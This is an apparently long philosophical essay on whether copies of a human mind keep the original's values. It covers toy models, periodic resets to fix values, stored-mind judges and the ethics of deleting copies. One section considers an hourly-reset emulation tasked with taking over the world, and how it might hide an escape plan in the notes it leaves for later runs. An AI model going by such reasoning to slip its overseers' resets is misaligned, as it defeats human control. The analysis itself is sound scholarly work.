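Suppose Anna wants a copy that will still agree with her on impersonal questions in ten years. The better choice might be a copy that doesn't change, or it might be one that changes as people do. A toy model with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

We can score Anna's position on some moral question, starting at 0 for both her and her copy. A trend shared by anyone with her mind, such as ageing might cause, moves both scores by μ every year. Each mind's own experiences also move its score up or down by a random amount, typically about σ a year and unrelated from one year to the next. Because these random moves partly cancel out, their typical total after t years is σ√t rather than σt.

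A frozen copy stays at 0 while Anna moves. It misses both the trend and her own random changes, so the typical gap between them (the square root of the average squared difference) is

√(μ²t² + σ²t)

A copy that learns at human speed follows the same trend, so the trend cancels out. But it adds random changes of its own to hers, and the typical gap is

√(2σ²t)

The learning copy is closer once μ²t² exceeds σ²t, which happens when t > σ²/μ². With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, that takes four years.

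| Years since the scan | Gap for a frozen copy | Gap for a learning copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 5.92 | 4.47 |
| 30 | 15.97 | 7.75 |

At first the learning copy is the worse guide to Anna's values, because it has picked up random changes that she hasn't. Later it becomes the better guide, because the trend it shares with her outweighs those random changes. Neither copy stays close to her, and the gap can grow every year even if a copy keeps learning exactly as a person does.

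With more realistic numbers, the frozen copy stays ahead for longer. Universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year in the Dutch panel. If a person's own lasting changes were typically 0.1 standard deviations a year, which is a guess, the learning copy would need 25 years to come out ahead. But the model fits only values that change permanently, and Kiley and Vaisey found that people's answers to most survey questions return to a baseline. Random changes in those answers don't accumulate, so neither gap grows much and the choice between the copies hardly matters.

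The result also depends on how separate the two lives are. If Anna and her copy read the same news and talk to the same friends, some of their random changes will be the same. Let ρ be the correlation between her changes and the copy's. The learning copy is then closer to Anna once t exceeds (1 − 2ρ)σ²/μ². With ρ = 0.25 this takes two years instead of four, and with ρ at 0.5 or more the learning copy is closer from the start. Regular contact could therefore help considerably to keep a copy in agreement with its original, even if neither tried to persuade the other.

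Anna could also run many copies and average their opinions. Their random changes would largely cancel out, leaving the shared trend. After ten years, the average of 100 independent copies would typically be 3.2 from her position, compared with 4.5 for a single learning copy and 5.9 for a frozen one. However many copies she ran, the average would not reflect changes that came from her own experiences, such as her father's illness. Averaging also wouldn't remove differences from Anna that all the copies share. If they all live in virtual offices and never get ill, their surroundings may give them a different trend from hers. In the long run, a learning copy stays closer to Anna than a frozen one only if its trend is in the same direction as hers and less than twice as steep.

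The same limit applies to speed. A copy that runs k times as fast as Anna has lived kt years when she has lived t. If the trend comes from ageing, the copy is ahead of her by (k − 1)t years of it, and the typical gap becomes

√(μ²(k − 1)²t² + (k + 1)σ²t)

If the learning copy runs at less than twice Anna's speed, then after σ²/(μ²(2 − k)) years it matches her values better than the frozen copy does. That takes eight years when k = 1.5. At twice her speed or more, it never becomes the closer match. After ten years, a copy running at double speed has aged twenty years, so it is as far ahead of Anna as the frozen copy is behind her, and it has also accumulated more random changes.

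If the trend comes from outside events, such as a long public debate, a fast copy doesn't run ahead in this way, because the debate unfolds no faster for the copy than for Anna. The copy still collects random changes k times as quickly, so it takes k times as long to beat a frozen copy. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year wait becomes 4,000 years.

Taken literally, the ageing version puts a copy running 1,000 times faster than Anna about 500 points from her after one year, which shows that a human trend can't be extended over a thousand years of life. Over shorter periods, it makes more sense to compare the two at the same subjective age. The copy lives ten years in less than four days. If ageing changes Anna's opinions, the copy is then a better guide than a frozen copy to what she will think in ten years, but a worse guide to what she thinks this week.

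## Can values be kept fixed by restoring a saved mind?

Restoring a saved mind would give a new copy exactly the values the original had on the day of the scan. An operator could keep those values fixed by stopping each copy before it changed and starting a fresh one. But a copy may object to being stopped, and to do useful work it has to learn about the work and the world, which may change its values.

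### Replacing every copy from one saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. One motive for forming such a group is productivity. An operator regularly saves an emulation's state and finds the state in which it works best, perhaps rested and not yet bored. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from that state and deletes the copy when the task is done. If the task requires background knowledge, one copy learns it first, and the operator saves that copy's state to start the workers from. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

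The same procedure would keep the workers' values fixed. Operators could test copies of a saved state exhaustively, watch how they behaved in staged situations and inspect the software directly. Once they had a state they trusted, they could run it briefly as many times as they liked. Shulman accepts that copies might normally change their values as their experiences differed, but members of such a group would agree to be shut down before that happened. A government could staff its police and army with copies of one saved state, replacing each copy after a short period of work. In Shulman's view, this could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Rival countries could also admit joint teams of inspectors, because resetting the inspectors would erase any secrets they had learned.

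Suppose a hospital uses Anna's emulation as an adviser on end-of-life cases. Every morning it starts a copy from the day of the scan, and every evening it deletes the copy. After ten years, the adviser still thinks the law should forbid assisted dying, because no copy has lived longer than a day.

The hospital has also preserved the mood Anna was in when her mind was saved. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people changed about half of their answers to moral dilemmas within roughly a week, mostly without lasting effect. A living adviser's passing moods would partly cancel out over the years, but every copy from one saved state starts in the same mood, so an opinion that Anna happened to hold for one afternoon could affect the hospital's decisions for decades. Saving Anna's mind on several different days and comparing the copies' answers would reduce this problem.

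Keeping values fixed is harder when the copy also needs new knowledge. If the hospital wants an adviser who knows about new drugs and laws, it could let a copy study for a day and save the result as the next starting point. After 3,650 such days, the adviser will have lived for ten years and may have changed as much as a copy that was never reset. To prevent that, the hospital would have to go back to the original scan each time and repeat all the teaching, which would take longer every year.

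In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson (2011) doubts that keeping copies so alike would be worthwhile. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that allows only one version has to use the one that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that stays the same while the rest of the mind learns. In a large mind, values may not be so easy to separate from the rest. As parts of the mind adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting those changes could be expensive.

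Hanson thinks the benefits are smaller than Shulman supposes, because property, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. But he expects workers in the same occupation to be copies of one trained emulation, which would help them agree with one another.

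These objections are mostly about cost. Hanson doesn't deny that a copy that runs for an hour will keep its values, and a dictator or a religious order might care more about that than about profit. His point about separating values from the rest of the mind is harder to answer by spending more money. If he is right, the hospital can't simply let Anna's copy learn medicine while keeping everything else in its mind unchanged.

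### A mind reset every hour

A 2011 forum post proposes finding a brilliant and ethical scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and running an emulation of that person at very high speed with the task of taking over the world and making it safe. The operator resets the emulation after every hour of subjective time. It can leave information for its next run, but only as a virtual book or library. Readers took the reset as a guard against the corrupting effects of power. One argued that values have less opportunity to change in an hour than in a thousand years, even if nobody can prove that an hour is safe.

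The book soon becomes too long. At 250 words a minute, someone can read 15,000 words in an hour. If every run adds 500 words, the 31st run inherits 15,000 words and spends its whole hour reading them. Limiting the book to 7,500 words would leave half an hour for work, but once it was full, each new page would have to replace an old one. A library would help, since each run could read only the parts it needed, but it would have to find them using an index that an earlier run had written.

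One reader suggested lengthening the runs to a subjective week, which would give the scientist time to read about 1.7 million words at 16 hours a day. But another pointed out that the longer the emulation runs, the more likely it is to stop wanting the reset.

The book can also carry a change of values from one run to the next. Resetting restores the emulation but leaves the world as it is, including anything the emulation has written. Suppose an hour's thought moves the scientist's position on some question by 1 point, and each run also adopts a fraction λ of the position that the previous run defended in the book. The position at the end of run n is then

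xₙ = λxₙ₋₁ + 1

If λ is less than 1, the position levels off at 1/(1 − λ) points from the start, which is 2 points if λ is 0.5 and 10 points if λ is 0.9. If every run accepts everything it reads, λ is 1 and the position moves a point every hour for as long as the project lasts, just as it would without resets. A high λ is plausible, because the book's author has nearly the same mind as the reader and knows which arguments the reader finds convincing.

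Some of this change might be welcome. Every run judges the book with the scientist's original values, so a good argument should persuade each new run, while a conclusion that came from fatigue or a growing taste for power may not. The resets therefore block many changes that aren't based on argument. But they would also have blocked the change that Anna went through, since reading about nursing a dying father is very different from nursing him. And a bad argument will still get through if the scientist finds it convincing.

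One reader remarked that even Gandhi might come to dislike this arrangement and find a way to tell his later selves how to end it. At 1,000 times human speed, the operator would reset the emulation about 8.8 million times in a calendar year. If the emulation has an independent one-in-a-million chance of hiding an escape plan in the book during each run, the chance that it does so at least once that year is over 99.9%. A defender of the scheme replied that the operator should start with someone whose willingness would last at least an hour. That would lower the chance in each run, but the chance would have to be extremely low to prevent an escape plan over millions of runs.

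### Storing a mind without errors

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) asks how an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Written instructions wouldn't be enough. The Bible still influences people, but nobody can ask its writers about a technology they never imagined. An institution that stored whole minds, which could be emulations or newly designed AI systems, could run one and ask it. Finnveden and colleagues expect designed systems to arrive first and to be easier to control, partly because human values change in ways such an institution wouldn't need.

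Keeping the file intact is the easy part. Suppose each bit of it has a small probability p of being wrong, and the institution keeps three copies in different places and goes by the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong about the same bit, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If each of three copies of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Suppose a mind takes up 10¹⁵ bits, each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the institution compares and repairs its copies annually. Over a million years, three copies would let through about three billion errors. With nine copies, the chance of even one error would be about one in eight million. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage.

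The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so the copies shouldn't all be in one building. The same method protects a mind while it runs. Several machines carry out each step of the computation, and the most common result becomes the input to the next step.

All this ensures that the machines store and run the mind correctly. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, it doesn't prevent changes that result from running it correctly. Anna's brain didn't malfunction when she changed her mind about assisted dying. If nine machines ran a perfect emulation of her through the same ten years, all nine emulations would arrive at the same new opinion, and the error correction would preserve it.

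### A stored mind as a judge

Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the stored mind switched off most of the time while other systems do the institution's daily work. If a case arose that the institution's goals didn't clearly settle, the institution would start the stored mind afresh, describe the case and ask for a ruling. Because the mind would start from its saved state each time, earlier work for the institution could not have changed its values. It would need to learn only what was essential to the case.

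"Lena" (2021), a short story by Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan, made in 2031. People run copies of the scan for decades. The file never changes, but by the 2060s the copies have become worse at work that requires judgement because they don't understand how society has changed since the scan. The story calls this "context drift".

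An institution can fix context drift by briefing the judge, but the briefing is an experience that could itself change the judge's values. If each decade takes a week to explain, a judge saved 50 years ago needs five weeks of briefing, and one saved 500 years ago needs almost a year, which is long enough for a person to change their mind about many things. The institution could save the briefed judge and start from that state next time, but it would then be preserving whatever values the judge had after the briefing.

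Whoever writes the briefing also has a great deal of power. Suppose an administrator wants Anna's copy to approve a new policy on assisted dying, and only one briefing in ten would persuade it. If the administrator can reset the copy and try another briefing after each refusal, the chance of getting approval within 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The copy that finally agreed would not know about the earlier refusals. The hospital could then truthfully announce that an adviser with Anna's original values had approved the policy. A complete record of every run would expose the trick. As a further safeguard, Finnveden and colleagues propose starting several copies, briefing them in different ways, and letting some comment on how the institution should brief the others.

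### Telling drift from learning

New facts ought to change some of a judge's rulings, so an unexpected ruling doesn't show that the judge's values have drifted. Finnveden and colleagues list three signs that they have:

- The original stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the briefed judge now contradicts them.
- A less-informed version of the judge hears a short but faithful summary of what the briefed one wants, or of how it reasoned, and is confident that it has broken a rule that should never be broken.
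- The ruling depends on the order in which the judge heard the arguments, or on something else about the process that the judge itself considers irrelevant.

Suppose a hospital had saved the mind of a doctor, Walter, in 1950. Walter helped write its rule against killing one patient to save another. The hospital now asks him whether surgeons may take the heart of a brain-dead patient on a ventilator. In 1950 doctors declared death when the heartbeat and breathing had stopped. Surgeons first transplanted a human heart in 1967, and a year later a Harvard committee proposed a definition of death based on the brain. After a month's briefing, Walter says that the surgeons may take the heart.

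Whether he has contradicted his rule depends on whether the donor is alive. A sensible listener from 1950 would say he has, since the donor's heart is beating, but many sensible listeners today would say he hasn't, because they consider the donor dead. The rule's wording is the same, but people now use "dead" differently. Finnveden and colleagues regard such shifts as especially hard to handle, because most goals depend on the meaning of other concepts.

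The test with a summary has a different problem, which is that the result can depend on which accurate details the summary includes. If the hospital starts a fresh copy of Walter and tells him that he will come to approve of cutting out a patient's beating heart, he will probably be horrified. If it adds that the patient's brain has been destroyed, that the patient can never wake up, and that only a machine keeps the heart supplied with oxygen, he may be less sure. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that limited AI systems could search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed version reject the ruling. Such a search would often succeed, because almost any large change of mind sounds alarming if someone leaves out enough of the reasons. They also suggest letting the less-informed version question the briefed one at length, which is fairer to the briefed judge. But if the questioner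 learns too much, it no longer represents Walter as he was in 1950.

The effect of order is easier to test. The hospital could start 20 copies of Walter. Ten would first meet someone whose life a transplant had saved, and then hear from critics who think doctors changed the definition of death to obtain organs. The other ten would hear from the critics first. If nine copies in each group approve, the order made no visible difference. If nine approve in one group and three in the other, the order of the briefing had a large effect on their answers. Even then, Walter's values may not have drifted, since in 1950 they may not have contained an answer to this question. Finnveden and colleagues would have the copies compare notes and discuss the case, which they think would remove much of the arbitrariness but perhaps not all of it.

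Neither a vote among the copies nor an average of their opinions can remove a mistake that they all share. If each of three copies has an independent 10% chance of a mistake caused by its own briefing, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if Walter's medical training in the 1940s has a 10% chance of causing a mistake, all three copies will make it or none will, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Error correction works well for storage because different disks rarely fail in the same way, but copies of one mind often will.

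A judge can show these signs because it has improved, like the man who grew up thinking slavery was natural and later rejected it. Suppose Walter had also insisted in 1950 that black and white patients must never share a ward, but rejects segregation after his briefing. He would show the first two signs. If a hospital discarded every judge who showed them, it would still be segregating its wards.

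Finnveden and colleagues recognise that their methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes that nobody wants. A sufficiently fearful institution could go further and keep its judges away from any argument that had unsettled earlier copies. It could also stop investigating philosophical questions, or halt technological and social change so that no new cases arose. Even an incoherent set of values might survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would choose this. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

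### What resetting does to the copy

One reader of the Gandhi-Einstein proposal called the hourly resets mass murder. Another thought they were more like surgery that removes some memories, since the operator immediately restarts the same mind.

Shulman gives several reasons why an emulation might accept its own deletion. It might agree with Parfit that psychological connections matter more than identity, so that being replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening out. It might also believe that deletion would end its existence and still consent, as a soldier may be willing to die for a country. Shulman suggests that a soldier who could do this once might do it a hundred million times if other copies were there to continue her projects. He also cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers believed or leaned towards believing that a person would survive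 if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. But the copy in that example remembers everything up to the moment of destruction, whereas a reset emulation loses everything it has experienced since the save.

These considerations make it credible that some emulations would volunteer, but they don't show that it would be permissible for an operator to accept the offer. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that much of this treatment would be wrong. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of people and then tries to make safe. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her settings and tests her again. It also returns her to earlier states in which she worked better. It finds that she does office work best when she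 believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including destroying her. The company can't easily plead self-defence, because it created the danger by creating her. They allow that a person might survive having some memories erased, but the company also deletes whole copies of Emma, leaving nothing behind. The distinction between erasing memories and destroying a person is hard to apply to a reset. An operator could remove the last hour's memories from a running emulation, or delete the emulation and load its state from an hour ago. The first sounds like amnesia and the second like death, but if the removal is perfect, both methods produce exactly the same mind.

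There may be no sharp line between resetting a mind and killing it. Schwitzgebel's essay *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* imagines conscious AI neighbours who are backed up once a year, and argues that for such beings "death" and "same person" will be matters of degree. On that view, the harm of a reset depends largely on how much it removes. Resetting Anna's copy after an hour erases only that hour, but resetting it after ten years takes away its friendships, its skills and every opinion it has formed since the scan, which is much closer to killing it.

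An operator could reduce the loss by saving the later state before restoring the earlier one. Bradley and Saad are doubtful about backups because each one someone runs is another person the operator must treat properly, and those never run may eventually be deleted. Still, a stored copy that might run again has lost less than a deleted one.

Consent is a better defence in the case of Anna's copy than in Emma's. Emma can't consent in advance to the process that creates her, and the company has to deceive her throughout it. Anna exists before the scan and could agree to the resets knowing fully what they involve. Hanson likewise imagines emulations settling the terms of a copy's life before it is made. But the copy may think differently by the time the reset is due. The operator is then like the wife in Parfit's story of the young Russian, whose husband later asks her to release him from a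 promise she made to his younger self. Bradley and Saad also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits someone else, as doctors do before taking a kidney for a stranger. If the operator chose or trained the copy to welcome its deletion, the copy's agreement is even weaker evidence of consent.

Bradley and Saad also accuse the company of stunting Emma, which means limiting her abilities for reasons that don't benefit her. The company deliberately weakens her capacity to change her own values. They think she should be able to reflect on her values and perhaps revise them, even if she began life content with her work. This objection applies to any scheme that resets a conscious copy to keep its values fixed, however short the runs and however painless the deletion, because the scheme is meant to prevent such revisions.

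Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious, but Bradley and Saad argue that even a small chance is enough to require a justification. They consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the probability that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. At 1,000 times human speed, the Gandhi-Einstein scheme involves about 8.8 million resets a year. If each reset would kill a being with such interests, a 1% chance that the emulation has them means 88,000 expected deaths a year. If the being loses only an hour of life each time, the expected loss is 88,000 hours a year, or about ten years of life. The expected harm therefore depends heavily on whether a reset is more like death or more like forgetting.

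One defender of the scheme called it hideously immoral and said only the danger to everyone else could justify it. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of such reasoning, since people have often used benefits to their own group to excuse atrocities against outsiders. Competition makes this reasoning more tempting, because each company can say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise succeed first. If they all say so, they create the race they fear.

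Finnveden and colleagues agree that frequent resets would raise "severe ethical problems" for human minds, but suggest that people might design AI systems that resets would not harm. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also caution against simply applying present human norms to digital minds, whose natures may be very different. These points apply least to emulations, which copy human minds as closely as possible and would presumably share most human reasons for not wanting to lose what they have learned.

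The reason for a reset matters too. A hospital that resets Anna's copy every evening, whatever the copy thinks, erases a day of its experience each time. If the hospital instead lets the copy run for years and resets it only when it comes to favour assisted dying, it is using the reset to punish an opinion. Resetting the copy selectively also makes it useless as a witness to Anna's values, because people hear only from copies that haven't yet changed their minds.

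## What does a snapshot of a moral outlook leave out?

At 40, Anna could have written "the law should forbid doctors to help patients die" on a card. The card would be a poor snapshot of her moral outlook. It would give her conclusion without her reasons, and nobody could use it to work out how she would judge a new case or what might change her mind. A brain scan would contain far more, but even a perfect scan made that day would leave out her father's illness, which came later and changed her view.

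### Five layers

The card contains only Anna's verdict and leaves out the principles behind it and the weight she gives to each. At 40, she thinks that doctors must never kill and that patients should decide about their own treatment, but she gives more weight to the rule against killing.

A third layer is the set of concepts she uses to interpret a situation. When she reads an article about a patient who asks to die, she sees a frightened person who needs reassurance, while another reader sees someone whose decision the doctors are overruling. They agree on the facts but disagree about which fact matters most.

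Anna can also revise all this. She can notice that two of her verdicts conflict, feel uneasy and give one up. Her setting prompts her to do so, including other people, her own body and something at stake. In her forties she has a father who needs her, a brother who argues with her, too little sleep, and a decision that will affect someone she loves.

By 50 she has changed her verdict, gives more weight to patients' wishes, and no longer sees a request to die as a request for reassurance. Her capacity to revise her views may be much the same as before, but the setting is gone because her father has died.

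| Layer | Written statement | Record-based copy | Saved state | Running emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | The ones she wrote down | The ones in her records, plus guesses | Present but inactive | Active, including verdicts on new cases |
| Weights and principles | The ones she could put into words | Guesses from her answers, mixed with the model's own tendencies | Present but inactive | Active |
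| Concepts | Only the words for them | Her words, with a sense of what matters that comes largely from other writers | Present but inactive | Active |
| Capacity to revise | None | The model's, not hers | Inactive, and incomplete without the learning rules | Active if the learning rules are right |
| Setting | None | Conversations and new records | Memories of earlier settings | Whatever the operator provides |

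The entries for emulations assume the builders reproduced the brain accurately. The layers also overlap, since someone who starts to see a request to die as a decision will probably give the request more weight.

### Why a list of rules is not enough

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that nobody could write down a reasonably adult moral outlook as a set of rules. However carefully someone drafted the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong to that person in some cases. The rules may never have captured what the person thought, so such cases needn't mean that they had changed their mind.

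McDowell describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Caring about friends only partly explains the choice, because the person cares about other things too, and on another evening one of those might rightly have come first. McDowell thinks nobody can rank their concerns completely enough to settle every such choice without first knowing what situations life will bring. A good person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. McDowell calls this the "perception of saliences".

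He also denies that good judgement always consists in weighing reasons against each other. When a brave person sees that they must act, the danger gives them no reason to run away, not even an outweighed one. Anna's tiredness can work the same way. It is an excellent reason to hire a night nurse, but she gives it no weight when she asks whether her father should live. A list would misdescribe her whether it gave her tiredness a small fixed weight or left it out.

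The argument works better against strict rules than against loose ones. The rule "A patient's wish to die always counts for something" might hold in every hard case, because it doesn't say how much the wish counts. But for the same reason, a list of such rules would make a poor snapshot. Anna could agree with the whole list at both 40 and 50, even if she had changed her mind about how much the wish counts.

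More examples would help, but no finite number of them determines how a person would go on. McDowell uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fit both the usual way of continuing and the pupil's strange one.

The same is true of Anna's records. If ten yes-or-no features might matter in an end-of-life case, such as whether the patient is in pain and whether the family agrees, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of case. If her records contain verdicts on 150 of these, 874 remain, and there are 2⁸⁷⁴, or about 10²⁶³, ways to fill them in with "allow" or "forbid".

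Nearly all of these ways are absurd, and people would reject them without thinking. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that we can rely on one another to go on in the same way only because we share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of which things are similar. Cavell called all this "the whirl of organism".

A language model has picked up much of this shared sense from human writing, so a record-based copy of Anna will avoid the absurd continuations. It has more trouble choosing among the sensible ones, which is where Anna differs from her neighbour. This may be one reason Peng and colleagues' copies were so poor at telling people apart.

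McDowell's argument doesn't count against an emulation, although it is also software, because its instructions describe how neurons behave rather than how anyone should live. McDowell accepts that knowing about a physiological mechanism could give us good scientific grounds for expecting someone to go on in the usual way. He denies only that there must be a general moral principle behind what they do. An emulation could therefore judge new cases just as Anna would, although neither its builders nor the emulation itself could state the rule it was following.

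### How one verdict can change another

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe one way people revise their moral views, which they call consistency reasoning. Their main example comes from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapses snow-blind at a family's door. The mother very reluctantly decides that they must hand him over, because the Nazis will murder them all if they find him there. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius appals her. She can find no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and the family shelters Jan.

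The reasoning starts when a person reaches opposite verdicts on two cases that look alike. They can give up one verdict or suggest a relevant difference between the cases. They can then test that difference on a third case.

Anna might have reasoned like this in her father's last year. He depends on a ventilator and asks the doctors to switch it off, and she thinks they should. A woman down the corridor has the same illness and also wants to die, but she isn't on a ventilator. She asks for a lethal drug, and Anna thinks the doctors must refuse. Anna's reason is that the drug would kill the woman, whereas her father will die of his illness. Her brother then asks about a greedy nephew who switches off the ventilator of an uncle who wants to live. Anna calls that killing, although the uncle also dies of his illness. So her distinction doesn't explain her verdicts. She begins to think that the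 patient's consent matters more than how the patient dies.

Anna could instead have concluded that the doctors should have left her father's ventilator on. According to Campbell and Kumar, people give up whichever verdict they find less tenable. We can't predict which verdict Anna would abandon from a record that lists both but leaves out how firmly she held each. Her saved state would include that information, since the strength of her convictions was a fact about her brain.

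A running emulation of Anna at 40 could follow her brother's argument without ever having nursed anyone. But hearing an argument once is often not enough to change someone's mind. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American church known for its hatred of gay and Jewish people. She left in 2012 after years of debate on Twitter with people who became her friends. She says the arguments were essential, but that she took them seriously only because these people were kind to her. A copy that the operator deletes every evening can't form a friendship that lasts for years, even if it hears the same arguments.

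It is unclear how often people change their minds this way. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, found that Campbell and Kumar's evidence came from three papers about order effects. In one experiment, people judged two ways of sacrificing one person to save five: pushing someone to their death and pulling a switch. They were more likely to judge the two alike if they read about the push first. They may have been trying to be consistent, but other researchers have proposed different explanations. Results from such artificial dilemmas also may not apply to everyday moral questions.

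Rehren and Blunden mainly ask whether reasoning improves the morals of whole societies, so their criticism doesn't rule out a change like Anna's. Arguments also have some measurable effect on individuals. Kumar and May cite an experiment in which students who had studied an argument against factory farming bought slightly fewer meals with meat in the following weeks. But few of the changed answers in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study came from people who said they had thought or talked about the dilemma. A copy that could reason perfectly but couldn't change in any other way might therefore miss much of what changes people.

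### What nursing a parent might teach

Some of what Anna learned may not have come from arguments at all. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that certain experiences teach us things we could not have known beforehand. Her example is deciding whether to have a child. Standard decision theory tells us to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

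expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

According to Paul, someone who has never had a child can't fill in the values, because they depend on what having a child will be like for that person. She compares the would-be parent to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. An experience is personally transformative if it greatly changes what it is like to be you, for instance by replacing your core preferences. Parenthood is usually both, so parents may no longer want what they wanted when they decided to have a child.

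Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, lists losing a loved one as an example of a transformative experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses watching someone you love slowly fade away. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many such changes build up over long periods, as Anna's presumably did.

If Paul's argument applies to nursing a dying parent, no method of copying could have given the copy what Anna later learned. Anna at 40 didn't know what the experience would be like, so the scan didn't lose that knowledge, and questioning her saved state for a year wouldn't reveal it.

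Several philosophers think Paul overstates how little we can know in advance. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that we can estimate the value of an experience even if it is epistemically transformative. Anna may have sat with a dying grandmother, and she can read memoirs or talk to friends who have nursed their parents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amy Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees, so someone good at it could work up from a familiar experience to an unfamiliar one. Paul has answered a similar objection about people who had cared for a much younger sibling. She replied that those whose earlier experience was close enough had already been through the transformation.

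Paul's argument also concerns what an experience is worth to the person who has it, whereas Anna is asking what the law should be. Her experience helps her answer that only if what a slow death is like bears on whether the law should allow people to avoid it. It plausibly does, since people who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about how bad the alternative is. But Anna learned what it is like to watch her father die slowly, not what dying was like for him.

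Nursing the dying does not seem to shift everyone's opinion of assisted dying in the same direction. If it did, carers' opinions should differ from other people's, but a representative Austrian survey, *Factors associated with the rejection of active euthanasia*, found no correlation between experience of end-of-life care and attitudes to euthanasia. It cites a similar result from American surveys between 1950 and 1991. In Germany, *What do suicide loss survivors think of physician-assisted suicide* found that people bereaved by suicide were only very slightly less liberal about legalisation than others.

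Yet individual carers often say that the experience shaped their views. In the focus groups described in *Attitudes Towards Assisted Dying in Dementia*, people who had watched relatives decline gave their relatives' long suffering as a main reason for allowing assisted dying. One remembered that she and her sister had wanted to smother their mother.

The survey and interview findings can both be true. If nursing a parent led 15 carers in 100 to favour assisted dying and another 15 to oppose it, many would have changed their minds but the average would be the same. Some carers may also hold the same view for new reasons, which a yes-or-no question wouldn't detect. Or carers may be wrong about where their opinions came from. In any of these cases, an operator who wanted to bring Anna's copy up to date would have to find out how nursing her father had affected her, as well as telling the copy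 that she had done it.

### Values that a person does not hold yet

The philosopher Agnes Callard asks how someone can work towards caring about something before they understand why it is worth caring about. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) adopts an account on which valuing something means believing that it is good, having feelings about it, seeing it as giving you reasons to act, and thinking these responses are warranted. Callard's mother values opera and would travel to Germany to hear it. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but she doesn't value it the way her mother does.

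A person's moral opinions and feelings can differ. The Dutch interview study *Navigating life when a loved one's (euthanasia) death is near* describes relatives who fully supported euthanasia in principle but had mixed feelings when it happened in their own family. A copy of one of these relatives built from survey answers would have reproduced their opinion but might have missed their mixed feelings.

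Callard distinguishes two ways people change themselves. In self-cultivation, they change to suit values they already have. Callard gave up vegetarianism because she valued being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary kept serving her meat. In aspiration, people try to acquire a new value. Callard began a doctorate in classics with only a vague idea of what was good about it, and spent long hours on translation to find out. Someone who knew her values well could have predicted the change in her diet, but her values when she began the doctorate didn't contain what she later came to love about Greek and Latin texts.

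*The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) addresses a dilemma that makes aspiration, the effort to acquire a new value, seem impossible. If the new value follows from the old ones, the person has only worked out what they were already committed to. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to them rather than something they did. Callard replies that the standard for judging an aspirant's efforts comes from the person she is trying to become. She already partly grasps the value and knows that her grasp is partial. *Proleptic Reasons* gives the example of learning to appreciate classical music, and argues that we couldn't derive the learner's reason by extrapolating rationally from their present desires.

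Anna's change fits this account only in part. The argument with her brother was closer to self-cultivation, because it started from verdicts she already held. She may have come to care, for the first time, about a dying person's control over their last weeks. At 40 she agreed that patients should decide about their treatment, but the idea meant little to her. But she nursed her father because he was ill, not to acquire a value, and if she aspired to anything, it was to understand what he wanted.

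Learning to love music also may not require a special kind of reason. A beginner might be curious whether it is as good as people say, and curiosity is an ordinary desire that a snapshot could include. But knowing that someone is curious about music doesn't tell us what they will love after five years of listening.

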